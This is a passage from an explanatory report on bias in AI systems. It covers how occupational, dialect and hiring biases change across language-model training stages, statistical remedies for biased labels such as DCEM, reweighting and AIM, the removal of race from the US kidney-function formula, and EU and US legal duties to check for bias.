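Most of these tests examine a finished model, so they can show that a bias exists but not when it arose. Finding that out requires versions of the same model from before and after each training stage. Companies rarely release these, but the Allen Institute for AI published them for its OLMo 3 models, along with the training data.

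Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, used four successive versions of OLMo 3 to write 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts gave each person's job and education but not their gender. The base model already wrote about women more often than American labour statistics would predict, except in the most male-dominated jobs. Tuning made female characters even more likely. The table shows the odds of a female character relative to the base model.

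| Version | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| After DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise a 50% chance of a female character to 76%, and a 10% chance to 26%. Differences between jobs remained, and carpenters were still nearly always men.

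Most of the increase appears at the first tuning stage, but some of it may come from a change in the prompt that the researchers had to make at that stage. A base model can't follow instructions, so they gave it the opening of a first-person account to continue, while they instructed the tuned versions to write a story. The later versions all got the same prompt, but their confidence intervals overlap so much that the further rise could be chance.

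Gadhia and colleagues also searched the 2.1 million examples used for fine-tuning. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model wrote about more women because the fine-tuning examples contained more women in those jobs. The search did not show which examples caused the change.

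OLMo 3 was also one of the six models that wrote animal stories, and none of the six used "she" in more than 3.8% of its stories. Models from one family can therefore lean towards women when writing about workers, yet almost never write about female animals. A single learned default, such as "people are male unless stated otherwise", can't explain both results. Finkley and colleagues had expected something like this because they theorized that developers correct for well-known stereotypes about jobs but overlook talking animals.

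For dialect, the closest comparison is between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the second of which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues rated the five adjectives each model most strongly associated with a prompt, from −2 (least favourable) to 2 (most favourable). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For tweets in African American English, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that the prejudice against the dialect came from the pretraining text and that tuning did not change it, although the two models may have differed in other ways.

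Hofmann and colleagues argue that the web contains parodies of AAE as well as open racism, and that developers filter out and train against only the open racism. They did not trace any of the models' associations to particular documents. Haq and Saldías cite research that found AAE in between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training collections, partly because quality filters remove it. This scarcity is a rival explanation, but it should mainly make a model bad at reading AAE, and it doesn't explain why the model would connect the dialect with laziness. In the 2024 tests, larger models read AAE better than smaller ones and were also more prejudiced against its speakers.

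Language models' bias in hiring tests has changed over time, possibly because of tuning. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real American jobs. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the candidate had a typically Black or a typically White name, and the model had to decide whether to call each candidate. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose candidates with White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often, compared with a gap of 1.6 points in an earlier field experiment with large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names, and nine significantly favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap.

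Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in tuning. This is plausible, because later models were presumably still trained on text written in a society where employers favour White applicants. But the study includes only one model from 2023 and no base models, and newer models also differ in size and training data.

The result may also depend on the wording of the job advert. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that open models favoured non-White candidates when the advert used inclusive language and disadvantaged them when it used coded phrases about cultural fit. Employers write the adverts, so their habits can influence a model's decisions after training.

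## Trials of remedies

Researchers have developed several remedies for records that an institution distorted or that annotators filled in by guesswork, and have tested most of these remedies on data they had biased themselves. In a rare large trial outside the laboratory, the American transplant system stopped using race to estimate kidney function and then gave waiting time back to patients whom the old formula had delayed.

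### Estimating labels for untested patients

Hospitals that count untested patients as healthy give the wrong label to every ill patient whom doctors overlooked. To correct this, Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, proposed Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM). Expectation-maximization is an old statistical technique that alternates between estimating missing values and refitting a model to the estimates. DCEM works as follows:

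1. Train a model to predict illness from patients' measurements, using only the patients whom doctors tested. Its estimate for a patient is ŷ.
2. Train a second model to predict how likely doctors were to test each patient, given the patient's measurements and group. This probability, t̂, stays fixed from now on.
3. Give every patient a working label, Q. For tested patients, Q is the test result. For untested patients, it is the current estimate ŷ.
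4. Refit the first model to the working labels, with a penalty that depends on t̂.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

In step 4, the model minimises the sum over all patients of

L(Q, ŷ) + Q · L(ỹ, ŷ · t̂)

where L is a measure of error and ỹ is the hospital's record, which is 0 for anyone untested. The first term keeps the estimates close to the working labels. The second compares the record with ŷ · t̂, the chance that a patient is ill and doctors tested her.

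For an untested patient, the second term lowers the estimate, and lowers it more if doctors usually test people like her. Suppose her working label is 0.5. Based on her record alone, one round of refitting would lower the estimate to about 0.47 if she had a 20% chance of being tested, and to about 0.35 if she had a 90% chance. Counting untested patients as healthy makes the group that doctors test more often look sicker by comparison, and the penalty counteracts this effect.

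The method assumes that tests are accurate and that, once the measurements are known, a patient's group affects testing but not illness. It also assumes that doctors know nothing about a patient's illness that is missing from the records. A doctor who orders a test because the patient looks grey breaks that assumption. Unrecorded information of this kind also causes bias reversal in Rambachan and Roth's model. If doctors never test some type of patient, t̂ is zero for that type and the penalty has no effect.

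Under these assumptions, a model trained only on tested patients would also be right, given enough data. DCEM is meant for the more common case where doctors follow fairly strict rules, so some kinds of patients are rarely tested.

Chang and Wiens first tried DCEM on simulated people in two equal groups. In the case they describe in most detail, doctors tested a quarter of everyone, and the group that was ill twice as often got half as many tests. They repeated the simulation with different relations between the measurements and the illness, and DCEM's median AUC was 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested people as healthy. Training on tested people alone gave a higher median, 0.815, but its lowest AUC was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for DCEM.

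To measure unfairness, the researchers plotted the share of ill people each model found against the share of healthy people it wrongly flagged. They drew one curve for each group and took the area between the curves, which is zero if the model works equally well for both. DCEM had the smallest median area, 0.030, but the next best method was close, at 0.034.

DCEM had little advantage when doctors tested very few people, because no method reduced the gap much, or when they tested most people, because training on tested people alone was good enough. It also had little advantage when the undertested group was the healthier one. This fits the 2022 simulations, in which undertesting a lower-risk group did little harm.

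The second trial used real records of 5,301 hospital patients to predict sepsis. About 90% of the patients had received a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as correct and then hid some of them using an invented testing rule. DCEM had the highest median AUC of the methods that worked from the altered labels, at 0.620. Its median fairness gap was 0.105. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps, although one of those ranked patients worse than chance.

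Even a model trained on the true labels reached an AUC of only 0.633, so none of these models would be much use to a doctor. The invented rule was also based on a standard triage score, so the simulated doctors had little chance to use soft information, and the trial did not test the method's most doubtful assumption.

### Testing some of the people passed over

A hospital could instead test a random sample of the patients doctors had decided not to test. This would show how many of them were ill without assuming anything about what the doctors had noticed, and it would include types of patient that doctors never test.

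The drawback is the number of tests required. Suppose that 2% of the untested patients in one group are ill and 4% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, the hospital would need to test about 1,140 people in each group. It would find roughly 70 ill people in about 2,280 tests, or one in every 33 tests.

DCEM needs only computing time, but it can't check its own estimates. Chang and Wiens acknowledge that evaluation is difficult because the true labels are hard to get. They didn't compare DCEM with random testing. A hospital could sensibly use both, estimating labels for everyone with DCEM and checking the estimates by testing a small random sample.

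Random testing is easier to justify for blood samples than for many other decisions. Police who frisked pedestrians at random would impose on innocent people, and a bank that lent at random would lose money on some loans. Random selection also doesn't make a subjective label objective. If Amsterdam had investigated a random sample of welfare applications, caseworkers would not have chosen which ones to investigate, but the labels would still have relied on the investigators' opinions.

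### Changing how people annotate

A "cannot tell" option is the most direct remedy for annotator imputation, but annotators vary a great deal in how often they use it. It can also be expensive. If 40% of the answers are "unknown", as in the relabelled OpenImages photographs, a developer who needs 100,000 people with a known gender has to pay to have about 167,000 labelled. Discarding the unknown cases may also change the make-up of the data. For example, if women in helmets and goggles are harder to identify than men, discarding the unknown skiers leaves too few women. Keeping these people in the dataset as "unknown" is usually better, unless the model requires gender labels.

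Rewriting the instructions costs less. In the 2019 experiment on tweets in African American English, workers who were told the likely dialect called fewer tweets offensive. However, developers would have to know each tweet's dialect to do this. The experiment measured only the labels, so it doesn't show how much fairer a classifier trained on them would be. In the Sofia project, the client could have defined its seven ethnicities better, but it might also have asked whether a model for recognising faces on phones needed an ethnicity label.

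Paying several people to label each item helps only if most of them would get it right on their own. The table shows how often a majority vote is wrong if annotators make mistakes independently.

| Share of annotators who would get the item wrong | Majority of three is wrong | Majority of five is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |

The first two rows might describe carelessness, or a guess that only a few people make. The last row describes a widely shared assumption, for example that a snowboarder in goggles is a man. If the snowboarder is a woman, hiring five annotators instead of one makes the wrong label more likely.

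Extra annotators are cheap for simple tasks and very expensive for expert ones. At the US$1.70 an hour that the Buenos Aires company paid, if each label took half a minute, labeling 100,000 images would cost about $1,400 in wages with one annotator per image and about $7,100 with five. If radiologists charged $100 an hour and spent five minutes on each scan, 100,000 scans would cost about $830,000 with one radiologist per scan and over $4 million with five.

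A developer who has already paid for several labels per item can keep them all instead of taking a vote. One way is to train the model on the share of annotators who chose each answer. If three out of ten people call a comment offensive, the model learns to predict 0.3 instead of "not offensive", and the platform could send such comments to a moderator. Another way is to train a model to predict each annotator's answer separately, as Orlikowski and colleagues did.

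The two approaches differ when a minority of annotators knows more than the rest. Suppose that two of ten annotators speak African American English and recognise a phrase as harmless, while the other eight find it offensive. The shares give the phrase a score of 0.8 for offensiveness, which is still mostly wrong. Separate predictions let the developer give more weight to the two who understood the phrase, but she has to know who they are, and many annotation companies won't tell her. Neither approach corrects a mistaken assumption held by all the annotators.

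### Reweighting and fairness constraints

Developers often inherit labels that they can't afford to collect again, so they adjust the training instead. A common method, reweighting, makes some records count more than others until group and label are unrelated:

weight = number expected if group and label were unrelated / actual number

In the hiring example, raters marked 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women as qualified, or 90 people in all. If the marks had nothing to do with sex, raters would have marked 45 in each group as qualified.

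| | Men marked qualified | Men marked unqualified | Women marked qualified | Women marked unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 50 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Weight | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| Weighted number | 45 | 55 | 45 | 55 |

The weighted groups now have equal rates, but the ten qualified women whom the raters rejected still have the label "unqualified". The weights would be the same if the raters had been right and only 40 women were qualified.

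Fairness constraints apply to the model instead of the data. Some methods train the model repeatedly, adjusting the penalty for each kind of mistake until the model satisfies a chosen measure of fairness. Others leave the model unchanged and set a different cutoff for each group. Blum and Stangl proved that an equal opportunity constraint can recover the best classifier from biased labels if the raters' errors are random and certain other conditions hold.

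It is hard to know whether either kind of remedy has worked, because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data. Suppose the developer lowers the cutoff for women so that the model approves 50 of them instead of 40, and the ten additional women are the ones the raters wrongly rejected. The model is now right about everybody, but by the raters' marks its accuracy has fallen from 100% to 95%, and all of its errors are approvals of unqualified women. The developer would get the same test result if only 40 women were qualified and the ten additional approvals really were mistakes.

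A developer in this position might abandon a good remedy or keep a bad one. A remedy that passed its test can also fail on new data, as Amsterdam's reweighted model did on live applications. If a better label exists, as it did for the American health-risk software, choosing it avoids some of these problems.

### Tracing unfairness to single records

Reweighting gives the same weight to every woman with the same label. In *AIM*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to find the individual records that reflect discrimination. They reasoned that a woman's rejected loan application is suspicious if similar men got loans, and more suspicious if those men's approvals were not flukes.

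The user first decides when two records are comparable, by setting the largest allowed difference in any number, such as income, and how many categories, such as occupation, may differ. AIM links comparable records and scores how similar any two are by how closely the links connect them. It then gives each record a credibility, c, which is the share of similar people in the same group who received the same label. The bias score of record i is

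b_i = Σ c_j σ_ij [labels differ] / Σ c_j σ_ij

where the sums run over everyone in the other group, σ_ij is the similarity of records i and j, and the bracket is 1 if their labels differ and 0 otherwise. For instance, suppose a bank refused a woman a loan, and four men are equally similar to her. Three of them got loans, each with a credibility of 0.9, and one was refused, with a credibility of 0.3. Her record scores 2.7 / 3.0 = 0.9. A reviewer can look up the three men who produced the score, which is useful in an investigation.

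AIM can then delete records with high scores or create artificial ones that resemble records with low scores. The table shows results for the Adult dataset, where the label is whether income exceeds $50,000. The equalised odds gap covers differences in both missed positives and false positives. SenSR is an earlier method meant to treat similar individuals alike.

| Method | Accuracy (test on sex) | Equalised odds gap, sex | Equalised odds gap, race |
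|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 84.4% | 11.6 ± 5.6 | 9.6 ± 4.1 |
| AIM, deleting records | 83.7% | 7.3 ± 2.4 | 6.5 ± 3.0 |
| AIM, adding records | 84.4% | 7.6 ± 1.8 | 6.4 ± 2.5 |
| SenSR | 82.7% | 16.3 ± 3.1 | 6.0 ± 3.9 |

AIM reduced both gaps by about a third with almost no loss of accuracy, though the margins of error are wide. Part of its success probably comes from balancing the numbers of high and low earners. Only a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, and AIM deletes records of women with low incomes or adds records of women with high ones. SenSR made predictions almost independent of a person's recorded sex but still widened the gap between men and women, which shows that remedies can conflict.

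Liu and colleagues tested the models on other records from the same datasets, so their results have the weakness described above. In addition, a high bias score in Adult means that a woman earned less than similar men, but her recorded income may still be accurate. Deleting her record might be sensible if income stands in for ability, but a lender that wants to predict income would be discarding accurate data.

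The method can also miss discrimination. If raters mark women down for career breaks and few men have had one, there are too few comparable men to reveal it. And when the bank treats two similar people differently, the comparison doesn't show which of them it treated wrongly.

Later researchers have tried other approaches, including Ceccon and colleagues' Data Bias Profile (2025) and Isley, Gaebler and Goel's rubric method (2026).

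### Taking race out of the kidney formula

Kidney function is difficult to measure directly, so doctors estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a lower number means worse function. A widely used formula from 1999 raised the result for Black patients, on the grounds that they had more muscle on average. In effect, it inferred each patient's muscle mass from their recorded race.

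*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the increase was 21% in that formula and 16% in a later one. Patients can begin to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. With a 21% increase, a Black patient's unadjusted result had to fall to about 16.5 to meet that threshold. A third formula, which used creatinine and a second substance in the blood, cystatin C, raised Black patients' results by only 8%. This suggests that better measurement left less to estimate from race.

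In 2021, after a dispute about accuracy, a task force of kidney specialists and patients recommended removing race. Some saw the change as an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others replied that dividing patients into Black and not Black was itself unscientific. On 27 July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based results from its decisions.

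This protected future patients but didn't help those the formula had already delayed. From 5 January 2023, the network therefore required every kidney programme to search its waiting list for Black patients who would have qualified earlier without the race adjustment, and to apply to restore their lost time. The programmes had a year to do this. UNOS's *New monitoring data shows kidney policies aimed at reducing health disparities* (2023) reported that more than 6,100 patients had gained time by July 2023.

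The first national evaluation appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had gained a total of 51,061 years by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years. The average works out to 2.4, which is higher because some people had lost much more. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the candidates received a kidney during the study, though some would have received one anyway.

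To estimate the policy's effect, the researchers compared transplant rates before and after January 2023 among 181,314 candidates, 31% of them Black. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began. It then fell by 0.1 per 1,000 each month, but the rate for everyone else fell just as fast, so Black candidates seem to have kept their gain relative to others. Boston Medical Center, where some of the researchers work, says the increase occurred both among patients who joined the list before starting dialysis and among those who joined after.

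The rate for other candidates didn't change significantly when the policy began. Doctors who wrote an accompanying editorial took this as evidence against the fear that helping one group would harm another. But candidates on a waiting list compete for the same kidneys. If the number of kidneys had stayed the same, a rise of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would have meant a fall of about 2.4 per 1,000 for the others. According to Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, a growing supply of kidneys may explain why no such fall appeared (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*). The comparison also had no randomised control group, and the ban on race-based results had come into force only five months before the credits began, so the effects of the two reforms are hard to separate.

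Many Black candidates received no credit. Oza puts the share who did at 27%, which must have a different base from the count of 21,119, since that count would be about 37% of the Black candidates in the study. Some of the others had never lost waiting time. But at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that only 109 of the 274 patients the network had identified as possibly eligible gained time. The hospital couldn't find the old laboratory results it needed for 104 of the rest. Another 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died.

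The remedy therefore had the same weakness as the records it was correcting. A patient who hadn't seen a doctor until her kidneys failed had no earlier blood test to show when she would have qualified. Khazanchi has warned that the policy may widen some inequalities by favouring people who had regular care. The policy also did nothing for patients who never reached the waiting list.

The network has since tightened the rules. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, proposed that programmes write down where they will search for old results and how they will confirm each patient's race. Confirming race matters even in a reform that removes it, because a Black patient whom a clerk had recorded as White would never have had her case reviewed. An OPTN notice (2025) gave programmes until September 2026 to tell everyone who had joined the list since January 2024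 whether they were eligible.

Patients have also filed a proposed class action accusing the United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs the waiting list, of encouraging hospitals to use the race adjustment. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports the network's defence that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate the scores. In institutional bias, each organisation often relies on a rule that another wrote.

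Other medical tools are changing more slowly. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for race-free eGFR in medication decisions too. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties have moved away from race-based tools. The kidney result doesn't prove that removing race will help everywhere. Rambachan and Roth showed that a model can sometimes be fairer if it uses race, so each formula needs to be tested separately against a better measurement.

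### What the law requires

The transplant network could order hospitals to search their records because it controls the waiting list. Most developers have no such body over them, so whether they look for bias depends on their own interests and the law.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit and welfare. Providers must examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. Their procedures must also cover annotation and their assumptions about what the data measure. As written, the duty therefore extends to proxies and labels as well as unbalanced data.

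The EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of its Digital Omnibus package, and the amended law came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new starting date as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the listed areas of use, 16 months later than first planned. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards before the requirements applied.

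The amendments also make some checks easier. Providers need to know people's ethnicity or health to compare groups, but European privacy law restricts the use of such data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the new law widens the legal basis for using data to detect bias.

The United States has relied more on liability after the harm is done. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act allows employees to challenge a hiring practice that has a disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations it funds. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so employees can still sue under Title VII, but they have less help from the government.

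They may also have less evidence. KFF's *Elimination of Federal Diversity Initiatives* reports that the administration has continued to cut staff, funding and data collection. Nobody can calculate a gap between groups without data on who belongs to them. In transplant care, a federal payment programme dropped its provisions on health equity plans in 2026. *Trump Admin Ends Biden’s Organ-Transplant-By-Race Policy* (2026), in the conservative magazine The Federalist, quotes the new rule as saying that transplant decisions should not be based on race. That rule concerns payments to hospitals and is separate from the policy that restored waiting time.

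Supporters of legal duties can point out that few organisations check for bias voluntarily. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) calls equity audits of medical AI essential but says that hospitals and vendors rarely fund them and regulators even more rarely require them. The health-risk software was already in wide use when outside researchers found that its label caused the disparity, which its manufacturer was then able to reduce quickly.

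Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments only postponed the problem. Conservative critics in the United States object instead that equity requirements push institutions to favour some groups. America First Legal, a campaign group, made this objection to the transplant programme's equity plans. The waiting-time policy is a poor example of such favouritism, because it gave time only to patients with laboratory evidence that the race-based formula had delayed them.

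A provider could meet a duty to look for bias and still miss it. In the hiring example, the developer could present a dataset with equal numbers of men and women and an equal opportunity gap of zero, even if the raters' marks used to measure that gap were biased. A regulator would learn more by asking for a second assessment of a random sample of applicants. Small employers could not do this well, since even a 10-point gap between 100 men and 100 women is less than one and a half standard errors. A company that sells the same software to 50 employers could pool their applicants, which is a good reason for Article 10 to place the duty on providers.
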